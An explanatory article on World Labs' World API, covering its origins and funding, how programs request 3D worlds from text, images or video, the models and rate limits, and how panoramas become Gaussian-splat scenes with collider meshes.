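# The World Labs World API: generating 3D worlds from text, images and video

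## What is the World API, and where did it come from?

The World API is an online service from World Labs, a San Francisco company, that lets other software request three-dimensional places. For example, an interior-design app can send World Labs a user's photo of a living room. A model named Marble then estimates how the visible part of the room extends in depth and fills in the parts the camera missed, so nobody has to model the walls or furniture by hand. The app gets back a set of files that it can use to show a room the user walks through on screen.

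World Labs opened the World API on January 21, 2026. The launch post, *Announcing the World API* (2026), lists five kinds of input: text, a single image, a set of images, a 360° panorama and a video. Each request produces one complete world. These worlds are often small, since World Labs described its 2025 results as mostly room-sized.

The model made up much of the room in the example, because a single photo doesn't show the wall behind the photographer or the back of the sofa. In *Marble* (2025), which announced the model's general release, World Labs acknowledged that Marble has to make up every detail that a text or a single picture leaves out. More pictures, taken from different angles, leave less to make up. A film director looking for a set may not mind invented details, but an architect who needs the true position of a door probably will.

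### The basic terms

An API (application programming interface) is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another, with a fixed format for the answers. A phone's weather app typically gets its forecasts this way.

A world model represents an environment well enough to generate, reconstruct or simulate it, though usage of the term varies. SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026) describes world models as neural networks that generate interactive 3D environments. OODA Loop's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs speeds up the world model race with Marble* describes them as systems that form an internal representation of an environment, which can be used to predict outcomes and plan actions. The first description suits a scene that a person can view and move through, while the second is closer to what a robot would need before reaching for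 an object.

A panorama is a single image that covers all directions around one point. Software usually stores it in equirectangular form, flattened the way some world maps flatten the globe. The image is twice as wide as it is high because it spans 360 degrees horizontally and 180 degrees vertically.

3D objects in games and simulators are usually meshes, which are surfaces made of triangles. Meshes are laborious to make. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, says that an artist traditionally models the geometry, unfolds the surface so that a flat image can wrap around it, and then paints that image. Making one environment this way can take weeks.

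A Gaussian splat is a soft, coloured, semi-transparent 3D ellipsoid, and a scene consists of very many of them. World Labs' technical documentation lists versions of each world with 100,000 and 500,000 splats, plus a full-resolution file. Splats can look photographic, but they don't provide a solid surface for a game character to stand on. World Labs therefore also supplies a collider mesh, a simple mesh that marks the solid surfaces so that software can stop things from passing through them.

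### The founders and the money

Fei-Fei Li, Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall founded World Labs in early 2024. Li, the best known of the four, is a Stanford professor who led AI at Google Cloud from 2017 to 2018. She developed ImageNet, a very large image dataset. According to Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024), ImageNet helped bring about the first computer vision systems that could identify objects reliably.

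The other three had worked closer to the eventual product. *What's In a World?* (Casado and Wang, 2024) describes their records. Johnson took his doctorate in Li's laboratory, became a professor at the University of Michigan and did some of the original work on style transfer, which redraws one picture in the manner of another. Mildenhall created neural radiance fields, or NeRF, a method that stores a scene in a neural network, which returns a colour and an opacity for any given point in space. Lassner built Pulsar, a renderer that draws scenes from spheres and predates Gaussian splatting (2023). Casado and Wang were explaining why their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in World Labs, and Casado was working part-time from the company's offices, so their praise should carry less weight. The technical record still helps explain why the company ended up delivering splats,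 since two of its four founders had spent years on ways to represent a scene without a hand-built mesh.

World Labs announced itself on September 13, 2024, with 20 employees and $230 million in funding. Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures co-led the funding, joined by the venture arms of the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Nvidia. World Labs declined to tell Reuters its valuation. Contrary Research puts it at over $1 billion. That may be right, but the same profile describes Marble as still in limited beta in December 2025, a month after World Labs had opened it to everyone, so its business details need some caution.

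On February 18, 2026, four weeks after the World API launch, World Labs (2026) announced another $1 billion in funding from AMD, Nvidia, the design-software maker Autodesk, Emerson Collective, Fidelity, Sea and others, bringing the total from the two announcements to about $1.23 billion. Autodesk contributed $200 million and became an adviser, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026). World Labs again gave no valuation. The dates suggest that it developed both Marble and the World API largely on the first $230 million. On September 28, World Labs (2026) announced that AMD, which had invested both times, had agreed to buy the company.

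### What World Labs means by "spatial intelligence"

World Labs describes nearly everything it makes as a step towards spatial intelligence, its term for the ability to perceive, generate and reason about 3D space. The company proposed in its founding statement to lift AI models "from the 2D plane of pixels to full 3D worlds" (quoted in PYMNTS's *World Labs Raises $230 Million to Build Spatially Intelligent AI*).

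Li gives the fullest account in *From Words to Worlds*, an essay published on November 10, 2025, two days before Marble's general release. She describes a driver parking by imagining the narrowing gap between bumper and kerb, and a half-awake person pouring coffee into a mug without looking. People do such things without putting them into words, and Li argues that a system trained mostly on words will be poor at them. She calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". She wrote that the best models of the time, even those trained on images as well as text, rarely beat chance when estimating distance, orientation or size, and that AI-generated videos often lost coherence after a few seconds. Her point about video was soon out of date, as by September 2026 World Labs was showing coherent minute-long videos from its later model Atlas.

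Li's remedy is the world model, which she says must meet three requirements. It must be generative, able to produce worlds that stay consistent in appearance, geometry and physics. It must be multimodal, accepting inputs such as text, images and gestures, and generating as complete a world as it can from partial information. And it must be interactive, outputting the next state of the world when given an action.

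The World API, which World Labs put on sale two months later, meets the second of these requirements well, since it accepts five kinds of input. It meets the first only in part. According to the launch post, a generated world captures layout, depth, lighting and spatial structure, which covers appearance and geometry but leaves out most of physics. The API is weakest on the third. A user can move through the living room from the example, but nothing in World Labs' description suggests that Marble would work out what happens if the user knocked over the lamp. A developer who wants that kind of behaviour has to load the room into a game engine or a physics simulator. Li did not claim that Marble met every requirement, and called it "only our first step".

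One reason to sell a first step is that the requirements are useful separately. Many projects in film, games and design need a place to look around in, but not a model that predicts how a lamp will fall. According to Li's essay, creative tools will come first, then robotics, with scientific uses further off.

### From Marble to the World API

World Labs showed its first generated worlds on December 2, 2024, as a research preview that visitors could explore in a browser. On September 16, 2025, it opened a limited beta of Marble, which let users make their own worlds. Marble was then the name of both the web app and the model behind it. World Labs' *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds* (2025) describes a fairly narrow product in which users supplied an image or text, explored the resulting world for as long as they liked, and could export it as Gaussian splats. The model generated environments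 and did not focus on central objects such as people or animals.

One of the testers World Labs quotes in that post was already putting Marble's worlds into a game project. The tester had to set up each splat file by hand and was looking forward to an API that would make that unnecessary.

World Labs made Marble generally available on November 12, 2025, with free and paid tiers. Marble now also accepted video and coarse 3D layouts, in which the user blocks out a space with rough shapes and the model adds detail. Users could edit a finished world, expand it or join it to another, and could export meshes and videos as well as splats. World Labs encouraged people to combine Marble with other AI tools, for example by making a picture in an image generator and then using it in Marble. A person still had to open the app, upload the picture, wait, download the result and load it into the next program.

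The World API removed the need for that person. For the first time, World Labs offered generation on demand inside other companies' software. A program could request a world when one of its users wanted it and show the result under its own name, to people who might never have heard of Marble. The launch post of January 21, 2026 announced no new model. It also does not mention coarse 3D layouts, which the app accepted, so the API's range of inputs was narrower in that respect.

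A World Labs case study shows how the work is divided between World Labs and OpenArt, an app for creators who compose pictures. OpenArt's users can upload an image, move around inside the resulting world, choose a camera angle and capture a still. World Labs generates the world and keeps it consistent from every viewpoint. OpenArt built the camera controls, the shot capture, the prompts for adding characters afterwards, and the export. A company like OpenArt still needs programmers who can display 3D scenes, but it doesn't need a department to build them.

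In *World Labs Introduces World API for Marble*, an article for a trade site on this kind of 3D graphics, Rubloff interpreted the launch as a shift from selling a tool for making worlds to selling an "infrastructure layer" for applications that need them. That seems a fair description of the intent. But the article follows the company's announcement closely and reports no test of the service, so it is weak evidence that the API worked as well as World Labs promised. World Labs also wrote that developers need no special setup or proprietary tooling, though they do need an account on the company's platform, a key that identifies their program, and credits, the prepaid units in which World Labs bills usage.

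### A different release in November 2026

World Labs has since released a second developer API, which is easy to confuse with the first. It is for Atlas, a newer model that World Labs introduced to selected partners on September 1, 2026. The company's *Research & Insights* page lists the public release of Atlas, with its own developer API, under November 12, 2026, exactly a year after Marble's general release. The next day, the Chinese technology site ifanr reported in *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (2026) that the model, which most people had seen only in demonstration videos, was now open to everyone.

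The "API" link on the World Labs home page now leads to the developer pages for Atlas, which adds to the confusion. The World API is the older service, from January 2026, and the worlds it returns come from Marble.

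## How does a program request a world?

A program sends World Labs a description, immediately gets back a record of the job, and collects the world about five minutes later. Suppose a user of the interior-design app from the earlier example has no photo of a living room and types a description instead.

### Getting a key

The app's developer first signs in to the World Labs Platform, the company's site for API customers, with a Marble account. According to World Labs' *Quickstart*, the developer then adds a payment method, buys credits and generates an API key. The key is a secret string that the program sends with every request in the `WLT-Api-Key` header, a labelled line ahead of the main content. Anyone who has the key can spend the developer's credits, so it should stay on the app's server and out of any code that users download.

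### Sending a text request

An endpoint is an address within an API that handles one kind of task. The endpoint for making worlds is `/marble/v1/worlds:generate`. The program contacts it with POST, the web's standard method for sending data to a server, and writes the request in JSON, a text format made of named fields. A request for the living room could look like this:

```
POST /marble/v1/worlds:generate
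WLT-Api-Key: YOUR_KEY
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "model": "marble-1.1",
  "display_name": "Brick living room",
  "world_prompt": {
    "type": "text",
    "text_prompt": "A small living room with a brick fireplace and a blue sofa"
  }
}
```

The `model` field selects a version of Marble, and `display_name` is a label for the developer's own use. The description goes in `world_prompt`, where `type` identifies the kind of input.

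The only required field is `world_prompt`, according to World Labs' *World API v1 OpenAPI spec*, a machine-readable description of the API's requests and replies. Developers can also add up to ten tags for finding the world later and change its permissions, which are private by default. A `seed` field takes a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295 as the starting point for the model's random choices. Developers commonly fix a seed to get the same result twice. World Labs states that purpose for another endpoint but not for this one, so developers may want to test whether a fixed seed reproduces a world before relying on it.

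### Waiting for the world

A connection held open for the five minutes or so it takes to generate a world could easily break, so the API replies immediately with an operation, the record of the job. The program saves the `operation_id` and periodically checks `/marble/v1/operations/{operation_id}` with GET, the standard method for reading data. This repeated checking, called polling, uses no credits, according to World Labs' *Pricing*. A program that checks every ten seconds would make about 30 checks per world.

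While the job runs, `done` is false. Once it turns true, a successful operation also contains the world. This is a shortened version with made-up values:

```
{
  "operation_id": "job-17",
  "done": true,
  "error": null,
  "expires_at": "2026-12-01T15:00:00Z",
  "cost": { "total_credits": 1580 },
  "metadata": {
    "world_id": "room-42",
    "progress": { "status": "SUCCEEDED" }
  },
  "response": {
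    "world_id": "room-42",
    "world_marble_url": "...",
    "assets": {
      "caption": "...",
      "thumbnail_url": "...",
      "imagery": { "pano_url": "..." },
      "mesh": { "collider_mesh_url": "..." },
      "splats": { "spz_urls": { "full_res": "..." } }
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `operation_id` | Identifies the job |
| `done` | True once the job has ended, whether it succeeded or failed |
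| `error` | A code and a message if the job failed, otherwise null (empty) |
| `expires_at` | When the operation record expires |
| `cost` | The credits charged, present only after a success |
| `metadata` | Progress information and the new world's identifier |
| `response` | The finished world |
| `world_marble_url` | A link that opens the world in the Marble web app |
| `caption` | An AI-written description of the world |
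| `thumbnail_url` | A small preview picture |
| `pano_url` | The panorama from which Marble made the world |
| `collider_mesh_url` | The simple mesh that marks solid surfaces |
| `spz_urls` | The Gaussian splats, in several sizes |

The world inside `response` is a snapshot from the moment the job finished. World Labs warns that the snapshot's name, dates, prompt and model may be blank. A program that needs them can fetch the full record from `/marble/v1/worlds/{world_id}`.

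Every program needs the finished world's identifier, but the field is called `id` in World Labs' *Quickstart* sample and `world_id` in the specification. Both documents use `world_id` inside the operation's `metadata`, so that is the safest place to read it. The program should save the identifier because the operation expires. In World Labs' sample, it expires an hour after the job starts.

The whole API is small:

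| Method and endpoint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| POST `/marble/v1/worlds:generate` | Start making a world |
| GET `/marble/v1/operations/{operation_id}` | Check a job |
| GET `/marble/v1/worlds/{world_id}` | Fetch a world |
| POST `/marble/v1/worlds:list` | List worlds made through the API, filtered by date, model, tag or status |
| POST `/marble/v1/worlds/{world_id}:export` | Get the world in further file formats |
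| DELETE `/marble/v1/worlds/{world_id}` | Delete a world and its files permanently |
| POST `/marble/v1/media-assets:prepare_upload` | Prepare to upload a picture or video |
| GET `/marble/v1/media-assets/{media_asset_id}` | Look up an uploaded file |
| POST `/marble/v1/pano:depth_to_rgb` | Turn a depth panorama into a colour one |
| GET `/marble/v1/credits` | Check the credit balance |

None of these endpoints applies to Atlas.

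### Starting from pictures or video

If the user has a photo, the program changes `type` to `image` and adds the picture. The text description becomes optional guidance, and polling works as before. World Labs' *Prompt guides*, which cover the Marble app, recommend images with about 1,024 pixels on the long side, an aspect ratio between 9:16 and 16:9, and a maximum file size of 20 MB.

A developer can send several pictures under the type `multi-image` so that the model has to invent less of the room. Each picture can include an azimuth, the horizontal angle in degrees at which the camera was pointing: 0 for the front, 90 for the right, 180 for the back and 270 for the left. These angles are relative to the viewer, not to true north. Someone who photographs the fireplace, then turns to photograph the sofa behind them, would label the pictures 0 and 180.

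A request can include up to four images, or eight if the developer sets `reconstruct_images` to true. These limits match two modes in the Marble app, which the API settings probably correspond to. World Labs' *Multi image prompt* explains that in the four-image mode, the user assigns the directions and the images need not overlap. Marble fills the gaps and can connect quite different environments. In the eight-image mode, called Auto Layout, Marble works out the positions to reconstruct an existing space. All the images must show the same space and have the same resolution and proportions. They work best when they overlap somewhat and are taken from roughly the same spot in different directions.

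Even eight photos of a house won't give a reliable floor plan. World Labs says Marble makes up whatever the cameras didn't see, such as the space behind a closed door or at the top of a staircase. The company suggests generating each room separately and joining them in the app.

A program also submits a panorama as an `image`. By default, `is_pano` is set to `auto`, so the service checks whether the picture looks like a valid equirectangular panorama. If it does, the service skips generating one. World Labs' *World generation examples* recommends setting the field to `true` when the program has already checked the picture, and to `false` for ordinary pictures that happen to be twice as wide as they are high, such as banners and collages. The override matters because only a real panorama has left and right edges that meet behind the viewer. Each world can use only one panorama, and the developer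 can't combine it with other pictures or a video.

A video can be up to 30 seconds long and 100 MB. World Labs raised the API's size limit to 100 MB on January 29, 2026, eight days after launch, according to its *Release notes*. The company's pages give different lists of accepted formats, but every list includes MP4 and MOV.

Most flaws in worlds made from video come from the recording, according to World Labs' *Video prompt tips*. It recommends one steady, uninterrupted take in which the camera turns 180 to 360 degrees, with zoom and exposure fixed. People and objects should keep still because Marble reconstructs a static scene. An app that accepts videos from the public would benefit from showing these instructions before the user starts filming.

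### Three ways to supply a file

The simplest way to supply a picture or video is to give its public web address, with `source` set to `uri`. World Labs' servers fetch the file without cookies or a login, so an address that works in the developer's browser may still fail.

For a file on the developer's server or the user's phone, the usual route is a signed upload:

1. The program sends the file's name and kind to the `prepare_upload` endpoint.
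2. The reply contains an identifier for the file and a signed address, which carries its own permission to upload.
3. The program sends the file to that address with PUT, the standard method for storing a file, along with any headers the reply specifies.
4. The program then sends its world request with `source` set to `media_asset` and the file's identifier.

Uploads have the same naming problem. The *Quickstart* code reads the uploaded file's identifier from a field named `id`, but the specification has only `media_asset_id`. A developer who copies the sample should check an actual API response before relying on either name.

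The third option puts the file inside the request, with `source` set to `data_base64`. Base64 represents any file as ordinary text characters. This option avoids a separate upload but makes the data about a third larger. World Labs' *Errors and troubleshooting* suggests it for small files.

### Automatic captions

If a request has a picture or video but no text, World Labs' service writes a description of the input and uses it as the prompt. It may also rewrite the developer's text. In a World Labs sample, the developer asks for "A mystical forest with glowing mushrooms", and the prompt stored with the finished world begins "The scene is a fantastical forest".

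Expanding a prompt of only a few words probably gives Marble more to work with, but expansion can be a nuisance for a developer who has tuned the wording and wants to know exactly what produced the result. Setting `disable_recaption` to true makes the service use the text as written, according to World Labs' *Generate a world*.

### Colouring a depth panorama

The `depth_to_rgb` endpoint is useful when a designer knows where the walls and furniture should go but hasn't decided how they should look. It takes a depth panorama, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour, and a text description such as "a warm cabin with wooden walls". A developer could make the depth panorama by placing a virtual camera inside a rough 3D model of the room. The endpoint returns an operation that, once complete, contains a link to a colour panorama. The program can then send that panorama to `worlds:generate`.

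World Labs' *Depth to RGB* lists two accepted file types. An EXR file stores depths directly. A PNG file stores them as fractions from 0 to 1, so a program that sends one must also supply the smallest and largest depths, `z_min` and `z_max`. The panorama must be twice as wide as it is high, or the service crops its edges.

The spacing of the PNG fractions matters a great deal. World Labs' example has depths from 0.1 to 100. If the scale is linear, a pixel with the value 0.5 has a depth of about 50. If it is logarithmic, the depth is about 3:

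z = z_min × (z_max / z_min)^0.5 = 0.1 × 1,000^0.5 ≈ 3.2

The endpoint's description doesn't state which scale PNG files should use, although the specification mentions logarithmic PNG files for a similar kind of input. A developer can follow World Labs' sample project for PNG files, or use EXR to avoid this ambiguity.

This endpoint partly substitutes for the coarse 3D layouts that the Marble app accepts but the API's launch post left out, though it gives looser control. World Labs says the textures only loosely follow the supplied geometry. `worlds:generate` also doesn't accept the depth panorama itself, so Marble has to estimate the distances again from the coloured picture. A wall could end up somewhat out of place at either stage.

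### Choosing a model

The API launched with two models, a standard one and a faster draft version. On April 2, 2026, World Labs added Marble 1.1 and Marble 1.1 Plus and renamed the original two.

| Name in the API | Earlier name | Speed | Size of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| `marble-1.0-draft` | Marble 0.1-mini | Fastest | Fixed |
| `marble-1.0` | Marble 0.1-plus | About five minutes | Fixed |
| `marble-1.1` | None | About five minutes | Fixed |
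| `marble-1.1-plus` | None | No separate estimate | Grows when the scene allows |

The old model names still work, but World Labs plans to remove them. They are also misleading, because "Marble 0.1-plus" is now called `marble-1.0` and is unrelated to 1.1 Plus.

In *Choosing a model*, World Labs recommends 1.1 to beginners and the draft model for trying out ideas and testing prompts. The draft model's world step costs a tenth as much as the standard one. World Labs says 1.1 produces better worlds than 1.0, and Rubloff says the same in *World Labs Releases Marble 1.1 and Marble 1.1 Plus*. Neither gives a measurement, so a developer with working prompts has reason to compare the two before switching.

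Marble 1.1 Plus, the more substantial addition, can add up to five "dynamic cubes" of space in a single run. World Labs doesn't give a cube's size in metres. Rubloff explains that earlier models generated a world within a fixed area, which users had to expand by hand if they wanted more space. *Marble by World Labs*, a guide from Scenario, which offers the models on its own platform, describes Plus as the strongest choice for large, open places such as landscapes and towns. The extra capacity would rarely matter for a small living room.

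It is best to name a model in every request because the default can change. World Labs' *Models* gives the default as `marble-1.0` and announces a later change to `marble-1.1`. The specification already lists `marble-1.1`, so the change has probably happened, and a program that did not name a model may have switched without its developer noticing.

### When a request fails

The API replies to each request with a standard web status code. A code of 200 means that World Labs has accepted the request.

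| Code | Meaning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | The request is invalid, or the input breaks the content policy | Read the `detail` field if there is one |
| 401 | Something is wrong with the authentication | Check the API key |
| 402 | The account has too few API credits | Buy credits or turn on automatic refills |
| 404 | The world, operation or file doesn't exist, or belongs to another user | Check the identifier and the key |
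| 422 | A field is missing or has the wrong form | Fix the field named in `detail` |
| 429 | The program has started too many worlds too quickly | Wait and try again |
| 500 | The server couldn't process the request | Retry shortly, then contact support |

The 400 code is the hardest to diagnose because it has several unrelated causes and sometimes comes with no explanation. World Labs' *Frequently asked questions* lists badly formed JSON as the most common cause. Some programming tools convert a set of fields to text with equals signs and no quotation marks, which the service rejects. This is often why a request works in a command-line test and then fails inside the app. A misspelt model name or a web address that World Labs' servers can't open can also cause the error. If none of these fits, the developer can send the `request_id` from the reply to World Labs' support team, who can use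 it to trace the failure.

Any app that accepts descriptions or photos from the public needs separate handling for requests that violate the content policy. The developer can't fix these requests in advance, so the app should be able to ask the user for a different description or photo.

A job can also fail after it has started. In that case the first reply has the code 200 and an `operation_id`, and the error only appears during polling, when `done` is true and `error` is no longer empty. A program therefore needs to check `error` as well as `done` before it tries to use the world.

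### How many worlds can a program make?

Each API user can start generating about six worlds in a rolling 60-second window, according to World Labs' *Rate limits*. The count isn't exact, so the limit may occasionally be five. Creating more API keys doesn't raise the limit, because it applies to the user.

World Labs limits how often a program may start worlds, but not how many may be in progress together. With six starts a minute and five minutes per world, about 30 worlds are in progress at any time:

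6 worlds per minute × 5 minutes = 30 worlds

At the same rate, starting all 1,000 worlds in a batch takes about 167 minutes. The last world needs another five minutes to finish, so the whole batch takes about 172 minutes. A program running nonstop could make about 8,640 worlds a day. The draft model would hardly shorten a large batch, since starting the worlds takes up nearly all of the time.

The limit could matter more to a consumer app than to someone running a batch overnight. If the interior-design app sends every request through one World Labs account, all its users share six starts a minute. If 60 of them request a room at the same moment, the last would wait about nine minutes for the job to start and another five for the room. An app that expects such peaks needs a queue and a way to tell users how long they will wait.

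## How does a picture become a 3D world, and what is in the files?

World Labs' service generates a 3D world in two steps, which together take about five minutes. It first makes a panorama from the user's text, photos or video, then turns that panorama into a 3D world. World Labs explains this on its pricing page because it bills for the two steps separately. If a program supplies a panorama, the service skips the first step.

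### The panorama comes first

Suppose the user of the interior-design app photographs the fireplace end of a living room. A phone photo covers perhaps 70 of the 360 degrees around the camera, so Marble has to invent the other 290, along with most of the floor and ceiling. At this stage Marble is only extending a flat picture. The similar system in *WorldExpand* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also starts this way, in part because image generators that can fill in a full surrounding view already exist.

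The panorama stage probably explains why World Labs prefers photos taken from one spot and videos in which the camera turns around. A panorama shows only what is visible from one point, so a video filmed while walking through three rooms contains more than one panorama can hold. World Labs doesn't say whether the second stage also uses the original photos or video frames, so details missing from the panorama may also be missing from the 3D world.

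The API returns the panorama as a PNG image of 2,560 by 1,280 pixels, or about seven pixels per degree. At that resolution, a two-metre sofa seen from three metres away spans about 37 degrees, or 260 pixels. The spine of a three-centimetre-thick book at the same distance is only four pixels wide, which is too narrow for its title to be legible.

The panorama also helps a developer find the source of a mistake. If a sofa already has three armrests in the panorama, the first stage went wrong and a better prompt may help. If the sofa looks fine there but distorted from the side, the second stage caused the problem. A developer could also make a draft world, correct its panorama in an image editor, and send the corrected picture to the standard model with `is_pano` set to `true`. Marble would then build the world from the corrected picture, though it would still have to generate whatever is behind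 the sofa.

### What World Labs has and hasn't disclosed

World Labs has described Marble's inputs and outputs but has said very little about how the model turns one into the other. TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models with new Marble* (2025) reported that the company had not disclosed the model's architecture, and took the export of Gaussian splats as a significant clue to it. More than a year later, the research posts listed on World Labs' site still don't include a technical paper on Marble. The post presented as a technical deep dive is about Spark, the company's software for displaying splats. Li and Johnson did discuss Marble's architecture in an interview with the podcast Latent Space.

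The biggest gap in World Labs' documentation is how the second stage turns the panorama into splats. Marble might predict them directly, or it might first generate views from other positions and fit splats to those views. The documentation also doesn't explain how Marble estimates the real size of a room or makes the collider mesh.

Published systems can show how a panorama might become a 3D world, but not how Marble does it, because the field still has no established method for building world models. Justin Johnson discusses why in the TWIML AI Podcast episode *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson*.

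### A comparable system, step by step

*WorldExpand* is a good example because it is recent, from November 2026, and explains every step. Its developers work at Beijing Jiaotong University and Tencent Hunyuan, the AI group of the Chinese internet company Tencent. Like Marble's second stage, the system turns one panorama into a scene made of splats, but there is no evidence that World Labs uses this method.

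The panorama can come from a camera or from another model. *HY-World 2.0* (2026) describes Tencent's panorama model, HY-Pano 2.0, a diffusion model that starts with random noise and gradually removes it until a picture remains. HY-Pano processes the user's photo together with the noisy panorama and has learned from examples where the photo belongs in the panorama, so it doesn't need the camera's focal length. It also treats the panorama as circular while generating it, then blends the pixels along the seam, so the left and right edges meet.

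Yin and colleagues take over from there:

1. A depth model estimates the distance to every pixel in the panorama. The system uses these distances to place each pixel in space as a coloured point. The living room is now a shell of points, with nothing behind the sofa.
2. The system looks for four useful new viewpoints. It tries camera positions on rings around the original one and rejects any that are inside furniture or beyond the walls. For each remaining position, it counts how many pixels would be empty if a camera there could see only the existing points. It divides the surroundings into four quarters and picks the position with the most empty pixels in each, since those positions reveal the most new space.
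3. The system draws the existing points from the four new positions, which gives four panoramas with holes in them. A diffusion model fills the holes in all four together, so that they agree about what is behind the sofa.
4. The system cuts the original panorama and the four new ones into 21 ordinary views each, or 105 in total. Another Tencent model, WorldMirror 2.0, estimates depth across all of these views. The system applies one common scale to the results and merges them into a fuller set of points.
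5. The points become the starting positions for splats. Over 1,500 rounds, the system draws the splats, compares the result with the generated views, and adjusts the splats to reduce the difference.

The third step is the most delicate, because four panoramas generated separately will show different versions of the space behind a sofa, which won't fit together. Yin and colleagues tested this by training a version that generated each panorama on its own. This lowered the average PSNR, a score in decibels for how closely an image's pixels match the true picture, from 20.16 to 18.27. The drop corresponds to roughly 50 per cent more squared error.

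*WorldExpand* also compares its system with Matrix-3D, an earlier method that generates a panoramic video in each direction. The most informative measure is an F-score that combines the share of reconstructed points within five centimetres of the true surface with the share of the true surface that has a reconstructed point that close. *WorldExpand*'s system scored 29 per cent to Matrix-3D's 20 on the team's own synthetic scenes, and 41 to 35 on a public set of synthetic interiors that none of the systems had trained on.

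Those are clear improvements, but the scores are still low. The test also supplied the true depth of the starting panorama, which an app with only a generated panorama wouldn't have. No system could score perfectly, though. If the model invents a plausible cupboard where the real room has a bookcase, the cupboard counts as an error even if a user would be happy with it.

*WorldExpand* takes about 45 minutes to generate its four panoramas alone. Tencent's earlier *HY-World 2.0* makes a whole world in 712 seconds (nearly 12 minutes) by spreading the work across several processors. It generates images along up to 35 camera paths instead of four new panoramas. Some paths circle important objects, some lead to the far end of the space, and others target gaps in the geometry. When the team fitted splats to the original panorama alone, the scenes had large holes, so a system has to fill in the hidden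 parts if users are to move away from the starting point.

Other teams have found quicker ways to make splats. *Genie Sim PanoWorld* (2026) describes a network that groups the points from several panoramas into small cubes and predicts splats for each cube, without fitting them round by round. *SplatAnything* (2026) cuts a panorama into wide ordinary views and turns them into splats within seconds. *Stepper* (2026) fits splats to several generated panoramas, but simplifies this by fixing their positions and giving each splat a single colour. Marble's five minutes would be long enough for either direct prediction or fitting, so we can't infer much about its design from its speed.

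### How Gaussian splatting works

Bernhard Kerbl, Georgios Kopanas, Thomas Leimkühler and George Drettakis introduced the technique in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023). They wanted to reconstruct real places from photographs and display them fast enough for a viewer to move around in them. Marble uses the same kind of splats for generated places, which may not be real.

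A splat has four properties: a centre μ, a covariance Σ, an opacity o and a colour c. The covariance is a 3 × 3 matrix that describes the splat's size, shape and direction. Software builds it from two simpler matrices:

Σ = R S Sᵀ Rᵀ

S contains the splat's scale along each of its three axes, and R rotates the splat. A splat with scales of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 metres is shaped like a cigar. Without any rotation, the cigar lies along the x axis, and its covariance has 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Storing scales and a rotation is safer than storing Σ, because the formula above always gives a valid covariance. The fitting process changes the stored numbers thousands of times, and arbitrary changes to Σ could produce a matrix that doesn't describe any real shape.

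A splat has no hard edge. Its density at a point x is

G(x) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This equals 1 at the centre and falls along each of the splat's axes to about 0.61 at a distance of one scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

To draw the splat, the software projects the ellipsoid onto the screen as an ellipse. In the method of Kerbl and colleagues, the covariance of the ellipse comes from

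Σ′ = J W Σ Wᵀ Jᵀ

W rotates the splat into the camera's frame, and J approximates the effect of perspective near the splat's centre. The software keeps only the part of Σ′ that describes width and height on the screen. For a round splat straight ahead, the scale on the screen is the splat's scale times the camera's focal length, divided by the distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a splat with a scale of 0.1 metres has a scale of 50 pixels on the screen from two metres away and 25 pixels from four.

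A single pixel usually has many splats in front of it. The software works out each splat's opacity α at that pixel by multiplying o by the ellipse's fall-off there. It then goes through the splats from front to back, keeping track of T, the share of the view that is still unblocked:

C = c₁α₁T₁ + c₂α₂T₂ + … + c_background T_end

T₁ = 1, and Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ(1 − αₖ)

T_end is the share left after the last splat. Suppose that a red splat with an opacity of 0.6 at the pixel is in front of a blue one with an opacity of 0.5:

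| Layer | Opacity at the pixel | Unblocked share | Weight in the final colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red splat | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Blue splat | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Background | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the two splats changed places, blue would get a weight of 0.5 and red 0.3. The order matters, so the software has to sort the splats again as the viewer moves.

Some software draws from back to front instead. It first mixes blue and the background equally, then lays red over the mixture at 0.6 opacity. The remaining 0.4 splits evenly between blue and the background, which gives the same weights as before. Drawing from front to back, however, lets the software stop early, once almost nothing behind is visible.

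In the original method, a splat's colour can also change with the viewing angle, which helps reproduce reflections. Tencent's *HY-World 2.0* drops this feature because its generated scenes showed hardly any such effects and fitting the extra colour data often produced false colours from new viewpoints.

### Why a splat can't serve as a wall

A game has to check whether a character's next step would go through a wall. With a mesh, it can test whether the character's path crosses a triangle, which gives a yes or no answer. A wall made of overlapping splats has no definite edge, because their density fades gradually. A developer could set the wall's surface where the opacity passes some threshold, but a slightly different threshold would move the wall.

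Systems such as *WorldExpand* add to the difficulty because they fit splats mainly to look right from the training views. A faint splat in mid-air may make no visible difference from those views, yet a character could bump into it. Splats hidden inside a sofa don't harm the picture either, but they don't help locate the cushion's surface.

Applications therefore usually draw the splats and keep the collider mesh loaded but invisible. A coarse mesh is enough for detecting collisions and makes the calculations faster.

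*HY-World 2.0* describes how Tencent's software turns splats into a mesh. The software draws colour and depth images of the finished scene from every training view. It combines them in a 3D grid, where each cell records its distance from the nearest surface, positive on one side and negative on the other. A standard procedure called marching cubes then places triangles wherever the sign changes. Finally, the software deletes small loose pieces and simplifies the rest. Averaging many views removes much of the haze, but it can lose thin objects such as chair legs and cables. World Labs may well make Marble's colliders differently.

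### The files

World Labs gives approximate sizes for a world's files in its specifications, apart from the smallest splat file, which appears only in the API documentation:

| Output | Format | Approximate size | How to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution splats | SPZ | 2 million splats | With every world |
| Medium splats | SPZ | 500,000 splats | With every world |
| Small splats | SPZ | 100,000 splats | With every world |
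| Widely compatible splats | PLY | 2 million or 500,000 splats | Free export |
| Collider mesh | GLB | 100,000 to 200,000 triangles | With every world |
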